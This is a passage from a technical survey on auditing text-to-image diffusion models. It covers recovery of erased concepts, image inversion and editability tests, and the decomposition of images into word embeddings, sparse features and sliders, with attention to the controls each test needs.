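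Given an empty prompt and latents carried over from the unedited model, the UCE model probably behaves much like the original and returns the original's picture, which would explain its 95.2% rate. ESD changes the model's behaviour more when the prompt is empty, and its rate is only 57.3%. The difference in rates may therefore reflect how closely each edited model follows the original rather than how much information about airplanes each retains.

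Weng and colleagues also tested a defence that serves as a partial control. Partway through generation, it finds the region of the latent where the object is forming and replaces it with fresh noise. This removes much of what the input supplied about the object but leaves the surroundings in place. With latents inverted on the erased models, the detection rate fell from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD, from 94.9% to 54.4% for UCE and from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler. Much of the original success thus depended on information in that region. The remaining detections are better evidence that the models can still draw the objects, although surroundings such as a runway or a stretch of sea may still indicate which object is missing.

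Retraining can supply even more. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, briefly fine-tuned erased models and measured how often a classifier recognised the erased objects afterwards. They used two procedures. One was DreamBooth, which teaches a model a new subject from a few photographs, and the other reversed ESD's training objective. For ESD, the average recognition rate over ten objects rose from 0.48% to 46.98% with DreamBooth and to 76.68% with the reversed objective. For UCE, it rose from 11.24% to 58.25% with DreamBooth and to 48.80% with the reversed objective. In a timing test on one object, each procedure took less than seven minutes on a single graphics card.

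Liu and Zhang infer that the concepts had been dormant in the weights. But DreamBooth can also teach a model concepts it never had, and some of their results suggest that this happened. The original Stable Diffusion produced a recognisable chain saw 77.25% of the time, whereas the UCE model did so 98.50% of the time after DreamBooth. Since it outperformed the original, the UCE model must have learned something from the photographs beyond what erasure had hidden.

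For the reversed procedure, it is unclear from Liu and Zhang's notation whether the original or the erased model provides the target for fine-tuning. If it was the original, the procedure copied the concept back into the erased model. Either way, there is no comparison with the time needed to teach the same objects to a model that never learned them. Relearning in 200 steps would be good evidence of surviving knowledge if such a model needed 2,000, but no evidence if it also needed 200.

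### Which ability survived?

The tests also rank erasure methods differently by how thoroughly they erase a concept, and missing controls explain only part of the difference. With RECE, another method that Lu and colleagues tested, adversarial prompts recovered the concept in 7.2% of images, but an optimised embedding recovered it in 58.2%. STEREO resists both kinds of text input, but it completed the concept in 21.2% of the images that the original model had worked on for ten steps. Adversarial prompts do no better than ordinary ones against Receler, but an embedding learned on the erased model raises the recovery rate from 15.0% to 56.0%.

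These results can all be correct, because "the model still represents the concept" may mean that the model draws the concept when somebody names it, responds to an embedding that no typed prompt could produce, completes a layout that another model began, or relearns the concept unusually fast. An erasure method can remove one of these abilities and leave another.

Which ability matters depends on who can use the model and how. If a company offers only a text box, users cannot enter an optimised embedding or a half-finished latent, so the results for typed prompts are the most relevant. Once the company releases the weights, anyone can use all of these inputs and also fine-tune the model.

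## Does it count for more if the image can be edited meaningfully?

A successful edit is better evidence than a reconstruction, because the edited picture contains something the auditor's photograph did not. If the edit turns the backpack to one side, the model has to supply a side that the photograph didn't show. But the edit is evidence only about the part the model added. A generator can recolour the backpack or move it to a beach while copying the logo from the photograph.

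The editability criterion is based on the idea that if a model organises pictures by their content, a small change to the latent should change the content in a sensible way. The network that always outputs zero fails this test. Because it only rescales the seed, a seed halfway between those of two churches gives a mixture of the two image latents, which would look roughly like a double exposure. A generator that draws one solid church at the halfway point does something the zero network cannot.

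### A face generator that returns cars

The founding experiment used StyleGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN generates a picture in a single pass and trains against a second network that classifies pictures as real or generated. In *Image2StyleGAN*, Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019) searched a StyleGAN trained only on human faces for latents that would reproduce 25 pictures of faces, cats, dogs, cars and paintings.

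StyleGAN normally turns its random input into one vector of 512 numbers, called $w$, and feeds it to all 18 layers. The early layers set the layout and the later ones add colour and texture. Abdal and colleagues could not reconstruct images reasonably well by searching for a single $w$, so they gave each layer its own vector. This extended latent space, called W+, has 18 × 512 = 9,216 dimensions. Ordinary sampling uses the same vector in every layer, so it never reaches most of W+.

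The search ran for 5,000 steps per picture. Its loss combined pixel error with differences in the features that an image classifier computes. The table gives the average loss and the distance between the recovered latent and the mean latent, which produces an average face.

| Subject | Loss (paper's units) | Distance from the mean latent |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.309 | 30.67 |
| Cats | 0.752 | 70.86 |
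| Dogs | 0.922 | 74.78 |
| Cars | 1.390 | 82.53 |
| Paintings | 3.530 | 103.61 |

The StyleGAN trained on faces reconstructed cars and paintings less accurately than faces, but still recognisably. Abdal and colleagues also ran the search on a StyleGAN with random weights and concluded that good reconstructions need learned weights, though they published only pictures from that comparison, without scores.

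Editing separated the faces from the rest. To morph between two pictures with latents $w_1$ and $w_2$, Abdal and colleagues generated pictures from

$$w = \lambda w_1 + (1-\lambda)\,w_2, \qquad 0<\lambda<1.$$

Morphs between faces looked like faces throughout. Morphs between other images failed, even when both images showed the same kind of subject. When the images were of different kinds, the outlines of human faces appeared partway through the morph. Abdal and colleagues conjecture that the early layers still build a face and the later layers add the appearance of a car on top. They conclude that StyleGAN can reproduce any type of image, but only the latents for faces are meaningful.

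The reconstructions followed the supplied pixels even for faces. When Abdal and colleagues erased the nose from a face photograph, the search returned a face without a nose. The generator had learned from thousands of complete faces, but the reconstruction did not use that knowledge to restore the nose.

A failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one. Abdal and colleagues repeated the morphs on StyleGANs trained on cats and on cars, and those morphs failed too. They attribute this to the lower quality of the training photographs. The car generator still represents cars, so a failed morph does not prove that a concept is absent.

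### Accurate latents are harder to edit

The latent that reproduces a photograph most accurately is often a poor starting point for editing. *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation* (Tov, Alaluf and colleagues, 2021) calls this the distortion-editability trade-off, where distortion is the difference between the photograph and its reconstruction.

One demonstration used a picture of a car that StyleGAN had generated from an ordinary latent. Inverting the picture into the extended space produced a latent that gave back a very similar car. The same edits worked well from the original latent but warped the car when applied to the recovered one. StyleGAN could certainly draw the car, so editability depends on the latent as well as on the model and the picture.

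To measure the trade-off, Tov and colleagues trained encoders, networks that estimate a latent from a photograph in one pass. They trained one encoder only to reconstruct photographs accurately. They trained another to also keep its 18 vectors similar to each other and close to the vectors StyleGAN normally uses. For faces, the second encoder had a higher pixel error, 0.05 against 0.03. But when 87 people compared edited faces from the two encoders, they chose the second encoder's as more realistic 85.67% of the time. The figures for cars and horses were 81.67% and 86.50%.

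Automatic scores did not settle the matter. Two standard measures of realism disagreed about which encoder gave better edited faces, and Tov and colleagues trust the human judgments more. They also devised a consistency test, which inverts a photograph, edits the latent, generates the edited picture, inverts that picture and then undoes the edit. With $\mathrm{Enc}$ for the encoder, $G$ for the generator and $f$ for the edit, the score is

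$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\Big\|\,\mathrm{Enc}(x) - f^{-1}\big(\mathrm{Enc}(G(f(\mathrm{Enc}(x))))\big)\Big\| .$$

A perfect encoder would score zero. For faces, the accurate encoder scored 54.67 and the editable one scored 22.32. Part of that gap may come from scale, because the score is a raw distance and the accurate encoder's 18 vectors were spread about 16 times as widely as the editable one's.

In *Improved StyleGAN Embedding*, Zhu, Abdal and colleagues (2020) had similarly found that accurate reconstructions tended to lie far from the centre of StyleGAN's usual latent distribution, and editable ones close to it. They measured this distance after transforming the latents so that the distribution was roughly standard normal. To favour latents near the centre, they added a penalty $\lambda\|v\|^2$ to the search, where $v$ is the transformed latent.

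In a user study by Zhu, Abdal and colleagues, people preferred the penalised method's reconstructions to Image2StyleGAN's in 39.2% of comparisons, but preferred its edits in 80.0% for age, 79.2% for lighting and 69.2% for pose. But when the researchers varied the strength of the penalty, the weakest setting gave the worst age edits and, by a small margin, the best pose edits.

A fair comparison of edits has to check how much of the requested change took place as well as how realistic the result is, since a picture that hardly changes can remain realistic. Zhu, Abdal and colleagues saw this with one competing method, which produced people who looked noticeably younger than the requested age.

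### Changing the weights to fit the photograph

Pivotal tuning gets around the trade-off by altering the generator. Roich, Mokady and colleagues (2021), in *Pivotal Tuning for Latent-based Editing of Real Images*, first find a latent $w_p$ in StyleGAN's ordinary space, where edits work well but the face may look like somebody else. They then hold $w_p$ fixed and train the weights $\theta$ until that latent gives the photograph $x$:

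$$\theta^\ast = \arg\min_\theta\; d\big(x,\,G(w_p;\theta)\big) + \lambda_R\,R(\theta).$$

Here $d$ measures the visual difference between two pictures, and the optional term $R$ penalizes changes to the pictures that other latents produce. The whole procedure takes less than three minutes per photograph.

Tuning reduced the reconstruction error from 0.40 to 0.09 on LPIPS, a learned measure of visual difference. The tuned generator could even reproduce face paint and hands. A standard pose edit turned the head by 14.86 degrees after tuning, almost the same as the 15 degrees before, but by only 11.15 degrees with latents from the extended space.

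Roich and colleagues also compared edits of equal size, so that a latent would not score well on preserving identity just because it barely responded to the edit. When every method turned the head by 10 degrees, a face-recognition network gave pivotal tuning a similarity of 0.78 and the extended space 0.77. On ordinary edits the scores were 0.90 and 0.85, so most of pivotal tuning's apparent advantage disappeared when the edits were equal in size.

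For an auditor, the tuned generator is a different model. At the same latent $w_p$, the original weights give one face and the tuned weights give the face in the photograph, so the difference comes from training on the photograph. The edit still shows that the original model had learned how heads turn, because the editing direction came from that model, but it doesn't show that the original model had learned this person's face. Similarly, if the auditor tuned the suspect generator on the backpack photograph before editing, the tuning would have taught it the logo.

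### Editing a diffusion model through its prompt

Diffusion models let a user request an edit in words, but simply changing the prompt and keeping the seed often gives an unrelated composition. Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, solved this by reusing part of the first generation. In a cross-attention layer, the network computes

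$$M = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right), \qquad \text{output} = MV.$$

The matrix $Q$ comes from the noisy picture, $K$ and $V$ come from the prompt, and $d$ is the length of the vectors in $Q$ and $K$. Each entry of the attention map $M$ gives the weight of one word at one location. Hertz and colleagues run the original and edited prompts from the same seed. At each step, they replace the edited run's $M$ with the original run's $M$ but keep the edited prompt's $V$. The original picture thus supplies much of the layout, the new prompt specifies the content, and the model's weights determine what that content looks like.

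The user controls how much of the source image carries over by choosing when to stop reusing its maps. When Hertz and colleagues replaced "bicycle" with "car" in the prompt and reused the maps at every step, the result was still a bicycle. *MasaCtrl* (2023) reports a similar failure with a different set of internal features. Reusing them directly produced near-copies of the source image that did not reflect the new prompt.

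Prompt-to-prompt works on pictures that the model has just generated, so a photograph needs inverting first. Sampling from the inverted seed with normal guidance then drifts away from the photograph. Mokady, Hertz and colleagues (2023), in *Null-text Inversion for Editing Real Images using Guided Diffusion Models*, correct the drift by adjusting the embedding of the empty prompt, separately at every step. If $z^\ast_t$ are the latents recorded during inversion and $\bar z_t$ is the current latent, they choose the embedding $\varnothing_t$ that minimises

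$$\big\|z^\ast_{t-1} - z_{t-1}(\bar z_t,\varnothing_t,c)\big\|^2 .$$

The weights and the prompt's own embedding $c$ stay fixed. Mokady and colleagues avoid tuning the weights partly because they think it damages what the model has learned. This makes the method better for an auditor than pivotal tuning, because the model under test is unchanged. But the corrections can carry a lot of information about the photograph. With 50 sampling steps, they are 50 × 59,136 numbers, about 180 times as many as in the image latent. The seed may also retain visible structure from the photograph, as DDIM seeds often do.

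### What current editing scores measure

Accurate inversion is no longer much of an obstacle. *DirectEdit* (2026) reports reconstructions whose only error comes from the encoder and decoder. *On the Controllability-Fidelity Frontier in Diffusion Editing* (2026) reports 33.7 decibels for a FLUX model with 16 steps and 38.2 with 32. Both scores are well above what Kim and colleagues obtained on FLUX.1-dev, so scores from different set-ups are not directly comparable.

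Editing still involves a compromise between preserving the source image and making the requested change. Researchers commonly test it on PIE-Bench, a set of real pictures with ten kinds of requested edit, such as replacing an object or changing the style. *Constrained Look-ahead Guidance for Interference-Aware Flow Editing* (2026) uses five measures of how well the source survives, from pixel error to spatial layout, and success at the edit needs a separate score. Mokady and colleagues had similarly used LPIPS to measure similarity to the source and CLIP to measure the match to the new text.

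*h-Flow* (2026) shows a trade-off between making the requested edit and preserving the source image. Raising the edit strength from zero to 1.5 increased the CLIP score for the edited content from 20.49 to 22.80, with a modest loss of preservation. Doubling that strength improved the edit little further and damaged the source more. Such scores should be compared with the score at zero strength, because a picture can score 20.49 without any push towards the requested edit.

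Better methods can ease the trade-off between reconstructing an image and editing it. *h-Flow* raised the structural similarity between source and edit from 0.62 with plain inversion to 0.70 (1 means identical), while the edit's match to the text hardly changed. *Editable Noise Map Inversion* (2025) also reports better reconstruction without worse edits when combined with an existing inversion method for flow models. *SSI-DM* (2026) still calls the trade-off fundamental. Its method adds noise to skip the unstable start of inversion, which makes the seed more usable but discards some detail.

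People's overall preference for an editing method can hide whether it preserves the source image, matches the prompt, or both. People compared edits from *Inverse-and-Edit* (2025) with edits from another method, UniEdit-Flow, in 50 pairs. They preferred *Inverse-and-Edit* 70% of the time overall and 70% of the time for preserving the source, but only 59% of the time for matching the prompt. With 50 comparisons, 59% is hard to distinguish from chance.

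These scores help a user choose an editing method, but they don't show whether a model represents the concept, because none of the comparisons includes a model known to lack it. An auditor has to work out where the parts of each edit came from. For the backpack, the parts would divide by source roughly as follows.

| Requested edit | The photograph supplies | The prompt supplies | The model must supply |
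|---|---|---|---|
| Make the backpack blue | Shape, logo and background | The colour's name | How blue fabric looks in that light |
| Move it to a beach | Backpack and logo | The new setting's name | The beach |
| Put the logo on a mug | The logo | The new object's name | The mug, and how a print curves around it |
| Complete a half-hidden logo | The visible half | A request for a logo | The missing half |

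Only the last edit requires the model to know the logo. Even then, a symmetrical logo would give the answer away.

### Face models that edit cars and fruit

Image2StyleGAN suggests that editing fails outside the training domain, but that finding does not fully apply to diffusion models. *Understanding the Generalization of Pretrained Diffusion Models on Out-of-Distribution Data* (Ramachandran, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, 2024) tested three diffusion models trained on faces. The models could edit pictures that were not faces, and they reconstructed ImageNet photographs at about 32 decibels, compared with 27.63 for the best GAN method.

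Ramachandran and colleagues moved between two pictures by following an arc between their seeds, which keeps the seeds at a typical distance from the origin. In a test close to the one StyleGAN failed, they inverted ten ImageNet pictures of cars into a face model and generated new pictures from points on the arcs between pairs. They did the same for fruit. The published examples show varied cars and fruit, although the model had trained only on faces.

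A good morph does not prove that a model learned the concept in training. Each new car came from the seeds of two real cars, and ten pictures give 45 such pairs. The face model may have contributed only a general ability to combine shapes and surfaces. Ramachandran and colleagues show pictures of the cars and fruit but do not score them. They tested generation numerically on babies, people in sunglasses, sketches and cartoon avatars, and the first two are still faces.

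Other edits in the study relied on methods or data from outside the generator. For some, an optimiser adjusted the latent to satisfy a separate loss, such as one for the desired pose. For others, Ramachandran and colleagues averaged the change in the latent across before-and-after pairs of pictures and applied it to new ones. These changes pointed in similar directions across pictures, with average angles of 0.07 to 0.12 radians for blurring, removing colour and adding a white box, compared with about 1 radian for the GAN. However, a model can blur a picture of a car without representing what a car is.

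To colourise pictures, fill gaps in them and enlarge them, the researchers trained an additional network on pairs of latents from landscape photographs. That network may have supplied the knowledge the edits required. When it enlarged 8 × 8 thumbnails to 256 × 256, the results scored about 32 decibels, roughly the score for reconstructing an intact photograph. A thumbnail with 192 colour values cannot specify a landscape that closely, so most of the detail must have come from elsewhere, and the result needs an independent check before anyone treats it as evidence about the face models.

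Models that take a picture as a direct input make this problem worse. The survey *Attention in Diffusion Model* (2025) describes an early example, BLIP-Diffusion, which takes a picture of the subject along with the text of the edit. Current editing models commonly work the same way. Such a model can put an unfamiliar logo on a mug because the user has supplied a picture of the logo, and it would do equally well with a logo drawn that morning. The result demonstrates skill at copying and placing objects.

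### An editability test with controls

A test could run the same edits on the suspect model and on a control model that lacks the concept, such as the public model the suspect was fine-tuned from. The auditor would freeze the weights of both models, use the same inversion method with the same number of adjustable values, and choose the edits before seeing any results.

For the logo, the most informative edit is completing a hidden half. The auditor must cover that half before inverting the photograph, or the seed could contain it. The program would then put fresh noise in the covered region and generate many completions, using a prompt that asks for a logo without describing it. A judge who does not know which model made each picture would look only at the filled region. The list should also include a few edits that both models should be able to make, such as changing the backpack's colour.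 If the control model fails those, its failure on the logo is little evidence about whether it represents the logo.

The models that Jang and colleagues fine-tuned with and without invented logos could calibrate the test. If the models trained on a logo completed it in 60% of attempts and the others in 5%, one success would multiply the odds that a model had learned the logo by 12.

Testing several photographs would help to show whether the suspect model has learned a concept or memorised a single image. If it completes the logo on a backpack, a shop front and a mug, at different sizes and angles, it has learned something that applies across pictures. If it completes only the original photograph, down to the stitching and the background, it has probably memorised that photograph. An edit direction that works on many pictures is also evidence that the model has learned something general, though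 it raises the question of whether the concept can be built from simpler ones.

Editability is a poor test of whether a model represents a memorised image. If a model can only reproduce a photograph exactly, it has no nearby variations for an edit to use, so the edit would fail even though the model had stored the photograph almost perfectly.

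## Can the image be broken down into concepts the model responds to?

A successful decomposition shows that a model has the parts of a picture and can combine them, but not that it has stored the whole picture, because a large enough set of parts will fit almost anything. If "backpack", "canvas", "fox" and "orange" together produce something close to the auditor's photograph, the model can draw an orange fox on canvas, but its training data may never have included this particular logo.

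Decomposition is more useful when the auditor starts from images the model itself generates for an ordinary word and looks for parts the word does not mention.

### A concept as a weighted sum of words

Each token in a text encoder's vocabulary has its own vector, called its embedding. A decomposition builds a new vector from these embeddings,

$$w^\ast = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, w_i, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0,$$

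where $w_i$ are the embeddings of $n$ tokens and $\alpha_i$ are their weights. The program then uses $w^\ast$ in a prompt as if it were a word.

Chefer, Lang and colleagues (2023) find the weights with a method called Conceptor, described in *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models*. For a concept such as "painter", they have Stable Diffusion 2.1 generate 100 pictures. A small network assigns each word a weight based on its embedding. The program adds noise to the pictures, and Stable Diffusion predicts that noise using the weighted sum of the word embeddings as its prompt. Training adjusts only the small network to reduce the prediction error. A second loss term pushes most of the weight onto the 50 highest-weighted words, which the method keeps.

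The test covered 188 concepts on fresh seeds and used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much two collections of pictures differ. Pictures from the weighted sums scored 9.8 against the model's own pictures of the same concepts, while the best rival method scored 18.2. Two batches of the model's own pictures scored 7.1 against each other, so there was little room for improvement.

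The word lists were fairly stable. When Chefer and colleagues repeated the procedure with new training pictures for concrete concepts, about 80% of the ten heaviest words and 58% of all fifty reappeared. They acknowledge that many combinations of words give the same vector, and attribute the stability to the small network and the preference for few words. The list therefore depends on the method as well as the model.

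### A large enough dictionary fits anything

Suppose that embeddings had only two numbers and the vocabulary had three words: fork = (1, 0), rain = (0, 1) and purple = (−1, −1). Let the logo's vector be (2, −1). Then

$$(2,-1) = 3\,\text{fork} + 1\,\text{purple} = 4\,\text{fork} + 1\,\text{rain} + 2\,\text{purple}.$$

Both decompositions are exact, but we learn nothing about the logo from either, because every other vector in the plane can also be decomposed exactly into these three words.

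Limiting a decomposition to a few words does not help if the vocabulary is large. In two dimensions, for example, if 36 words point in directions 10 degrees apart, every possible target lies within 5 degrees of some word. A one-word decomposition can then always reach a cosine similarity of at least 0.996 with the target.

Real embeddings have far more dimensions, which makes the problem milder. Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses 1,024 numbers per token, and Conceptor picks its 50 words from 5,000 candidates. If all these vectors pointed in random directions, 50 words chosen in advance would capture about 5% of the squared length of an unrelated target. The best 50 of the 5,000 would capture about a quarter, only because they were selected to fit the target. Specifying which 50 were selected takes about 400 bits, roughly two and a half times what a ten-token prompt can encode. Real word embeddings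 are not random, so an auditor would have to measure this baseline.

A good fit needs three further checks before it counts as evidence. The combination should work from fresh seeds and on pictures of the concept that the search never used. The same procedure should also do worse on unrelated targets that the model cannot draw. Chefer and colleagues ran the first two checks, and Conceptor did well on both. They had no equivalent of the third, because all their target pictures came from Stable Diffusion itself. The 14 logos that Jang and colleagues found SDXL unable to generate would make good unrelated targets for that model. If these logos decompose as well as the suspect logo does, the suspect logo's fit does not count as evidence.

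### Searching for a readable prompt

A user cannot type a weighted sum. Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, search for a prompt made of actual tokens. Their method, PEZ, keeps a list of adjustable vectors. At each step it finds the real token nearest each vector, measures how well those tokens match the picture, and adjusts the vectors accordingly. After 3,000 steps it returns the nearest tokens as the prompt.

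The search uses only CLIP to match a prompt to the target image. Stable Diffusion 2 then draws new pictures from the finished prompt. Wen and colleagues scored those pictures with a larger CLIP model that the search had not used, averaging over five seeds for 100 targets from each of four collections. With eight-token prompts, similarity to the target ranged from 0.602 for celebrity portraits to 0.711 for AI-generated art. Another tool, which used about 77 tokens and a large bank of phrases, scored 0.558 on the portraits and 0.762 on the art.

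Longer prompts always matched the target better during the search, but beyond about 16 tokens, the pictures generated from them became less similar to the target. This is an example of the dictionary problem, and it showed up only in the newly generated pictures.

The prompts are only partly readable. One contained "milkyway" and "campfire", the two main elements of its target, along with fragments that are not words. In a user study by Chefer and colleagues, people picked the PEZ prompt as the best description of a concept in 3.1% of 160 responses and Conceptor's word list in 70%.

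Eight tokens carry at most 125 bits. If they made the model draw the exact logo from many seeds, the logo's shape would have to come from the model. A prompt that only produces backpacks of the right colour gives no information about the logo.

### Concepts that no word names

The parts need not be existing words. Liu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Compositional Concepts Discovery with Text-to-Image Generative Models*, started with unlabelled pictures and learned a small library of new embeddings $c^1,\dots,c^K$ that all the pictures share. Each picture $i$ gets its own weights $w_i^k$, which add up to 1. The method combines noise guesses instead of words:

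$$\epsilon_{\text{comb}} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_i^k\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c^k) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big].$$

This is the guidance rule applied to several prompts at once. Training adjusts the library and the weights until the combined prediction matches the noise in every picture.

In one test, Liu and colleagues mixed 25 ImageNet photographs from five classes and had their method learn five concepts from them. Across four such sets, a classifier confidently recognised one of the right classes in 55.7% of the pictures generated from the learned concepts. The figure was 51.4% when the photographs were first sorted into groups with CLIP and one embedding was then learned per group. The results for Liu and colleagues' method ranged from 26.6% to 82.8% across the four sets.

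In a held-out test, they also froze the library, fitted only the weights for 100 new photographs, and tried to identify each photograph's class from its weights. This worked 62.75% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, so the learned concepts apply beyond the pictures that produced them. Clustering CLIP's features, which doesn't involve the generator, reached 73.5%.

This could let an auditor give an unknown logo its own entry in the library. But a learned embedding can take in the logo's appearance from the photographs, like the freely optimised text embeddings in the erasure tests.

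### Features inside the network

A sparse autoencoder applies the same weighted sum to the network's internal activity. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the underlying assumption, the superposition hypothesis: a network encodes many more concepts than its activity has dimensions, and only a few are active at once. If $h$ is the activity at one location in the picture, the autoencoder learns a dictionary of feature vectors $f_j$ such that

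$$h \approx \sum_j s_j f_j,$$

with most of the coefficients $s_j$ equal to zero.

In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained such dictionaries on SDXL Turbo, a fast version of SDXL. They collected activity from 1.5 million prompts at four places in the network. Their best dictionaries had 5,120 features, with up to 160 active at once. The fit improved with dictionary size, as it would for any dictionary, so they also tested what the features do.

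In one experiment, researchers gave the model two nearly identical prompts, one for a pig and one for a bunny, with the same seed. They then took the most distinctive sparse features, which come from a dictionary, from the pig's region and added them to the bunny's picture, which took on traits of a pig. In eight of nine kinds of edit, changing sparse features made the picture match the new prompt better than changing individual neurons did, for the same amount of change to the picture. Adding the raw difference in activity, without a dictionary, was also highly effective. A successful edit shows that the network uses a feature's direction, but the dictionary's features may not be the network's real parts.

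Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give reason to doubt that sparse autoencoders find the concepts a model responds to. They built artificial data from 3,200 known features with realistic, uneven frequencies. All four kinds of autoencoder they tested explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features. The fourth, the kind that Surkov and colleagues used, recovered 43%. On language models, dictionaries constrained to random values scored 0.73 for causal editing, against 0.72 for fully trained ones. These figures may not hold for image generators, but a random dictionary is an easy control to add.

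In the artificial data, the autoencoders recovered almost only the most frequent features. A logo that appears in a small fraction of pictures is the sort of feature they would miss.

Researchers are extending these tools to newer generators. *D-Scope* (2026) collects the image patches where each feature is active, so people can check what the feature responds to. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces how features in a fast version of FLUX.1 influence one another. *RAIGen* (2026) ranks features to find rare attributes, which is closer to an auditor's task. More of RAIGen's highest-ranked features were hard to interpret in FLUX.1 than in older designs.

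Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, used sparse features to test models after concept erasure. They found features that respond to a concept in the original model, then added the matching directions to the edited model's activations on held-out scenes. As a control, they added random features at the same strength. After erasure with UCE, a detector found cats in 76% of outputs with the chosen features and in none with the random ones. For the ASICS logo, the rate was 27% after UCE and at most 9% after four other methods, compared with 78% for the unedited model. These figures are somewhat inflated because each comes from the better of two ways of choosing where to intervene.

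The random control shows that the direction matters. But the direction came from the original model, so it may have brought some of the concept into the edited model. Shi and colleagues claim only that the edited model responds to the direction. Reconstruction quality hardly mattered here. In one test, the recovery rate was the same when the dictionary explained 47% of the variance as when it explained 78%.

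### The variations a prompt leaves open

All these methods need a target. Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SliderSpace*, instead map the ways in which a model's pictures vary for one prompt. They generate about 5,000 pictures from different seeds, convert them to CLIP vectors, and compute the principal components $v_i$, the perpendicular directions along which those vectors vary most. For each component they train a small add-on to the model's weights, called a slider, with the loss

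$$1-\cos(\Delta\phi_i,\, v_i),$$

where $\Delta\phi_i$ is the change that the slider causes in a picture's CLIP vector. Finding 64 directions takes under two hours on one graphics card.

The main experiments used SDXL-DMD, a version of SDXL that generates an image in four steps. The method also ran on SDXL, SDXL Turbo and FLUX Schnell. To test the method, Gandikota and colleagues switched on three random sliders per picture and asked people to compare grids of pictures. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the sliders won.

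| Sliders compared with | More diverse | More useful |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts: SDXL-DMD alone | 72.4 | 66.0 |
| Concepts: SDXL-DMD with prompts varied by a language model | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Concepts: SDXL | 65.3 | 61.2 |
| Art styles: prompts naming real artists | 54 | 63 |
| Art styles: prompts written by a language model | 73 | 67 |
| Art styles: one generic prompt | 87 | 88 |

The near tie with real artists is the most striking result because the artist list came from an exhaustive manual search, which found 4,388 artists SDXL could imitate. A general set of sliders also restored variety that SDXL-DMD had lost. With the sliders, SDXL-DMD's FID on 30,000 everyday captions fell from 15.52 to 12.12, close to SDXL's 11.72.

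The directions are not always the ones a person would choose. Adobe Research (2025), which employs several of the researchers, reports that the team expected sliders for a dog's ears or tail, but the model's pictures varied more by how much the dog resembled a golden retriever or a pit bull.

The map has two weaknesses as evidence about a particular model. First, which differences count depends on CLIP. When Gandikota and colleagues analysed the generator's output directly, they got directions for colour and shape instead of meaning. Second, they generated the sample pictures for the concept and art experiments with SDXL but trained the sliders on SDXL-DMD, so some of the variety may have come from SDXL through training.

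An auditor could run the method on "backpack" and look for a slider that adds a logo. But principal components mostly capture common variation, so a logo on one backpack in a thousand, which would appear in about five of the 5,000 samples, would be unlikely to get its own slider.

### New, memorised or not yet promptable

A photograph taken this morning of a red backpack on a beach could probably be broken down well into concepts the model responds to. The model was not trained on the photograph, but it can draw backpacks and beaches. Different random seeds would produce different backpacks and beaches, which suggests that the model is assembling parts.

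A memorised image should behave differently, because its caption returns nearly the same picture from every seed. Reducing the weight of one word should either change very little or lose the picture altogether. This is a prediction, since Chefer and colleagues decomposed general concepts, not memorised captions. Kim and No blanked out the vectors for the prompt's words and found that memorised pictures still partly appeared, which fits the prediction. Decomposition, like editing, is therefore a poor test for memorised images.

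A model may also be able to combine two concepts before ordinary prompts can make it do so. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small diffusion models on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones. With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs succeeded after about 8,000 steps and others never did. When Park and colleagues added the direction for "blue" to the model's internal activity, all five succeeded from about 6,000 steps. Exaggerating the colour value in the input also worked from about then.

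This experiment has a control that most erasure studies lack, because the same interventions were also tried on the same models earlier in training. They failed there, so the added direction could not have supplied the small blue circle by itself. Park and colleagues also took the part of a finished model that processes the prompt and put it into earlier versions of that model. Ordinary prompts then began to work at about the same point in training as the interventions. The researchers infer that the model first learns to combine the concepts and only later learns to connect the prompt to that ability.

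They found a similar gap with photographs of celebrities. One model never learned to draw women with hats from ordinary prompts in two million training steps, but interventions on its internals could produce them after about half a million. Most of the other evidence comes from simple shapes with two or three attributes, and large text-to-image models may behave differently. Still, an auditor who tests only ordinary prompts could miss a combination that the model can draw.

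### Finding a link nobody mentioned

Chefer and colleagues used decomposition to look for hidden associations. They took 100 pictures generated for "painter" and removed words from the weighted sum one at a time, keeping the seed fixed. If the new picture had almost the same meaning, as measured by CLIP, they discarded the word. In 67 of the 100 pictures, the remaining words included the name of a famous artist, though the prompt named none. Removing those names changed the painting in the picture or made it disappear.

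The concept "president" broke down into names such as Obama, Trump and Biden. Taking "Trump" out of one picture left a president who looked more like Obama. Chefer and colleagues suggest that a model can memorise by mixing several familiar examples, and a search for exact copies would miss this kind of memorisation.

These links suggest how the model handles the original word but do not yet prove it. The experiment removes "Monet" from a weighted sum that imitates "painter", but the prompt "painter" never contained "Monet". On held-out pictures, the weighted sum also predicted noise better than the concept's own name did, so it includes details that the name does not specify. Words also change meaning in combination. For example, "link" alone produces a video-game character, but in the sum for "bridge" it adds a solid span. The figure of 67 also needs a comparison, such as the share of "photographer"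 pictures that depend on a painter's name.

The auditor could decompose the suspect model's pictures for "backpack" and check the resulting concepts for a brand. If removing the brand's name also removed the logo but left the rest of the picture unchanged, the auditor would have found a link between the name and the logo. An invented logo may have no token, so the auditor would have to use a learned concept or a sparse feature instead. Either way, the logo has to appear in the pictures the auditor decomposes. If the model puts it on one backpack in a thousand, a set of 100 pictures has about a 90% chance of not containing it.

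## What does the model produce when nobody asks for it?

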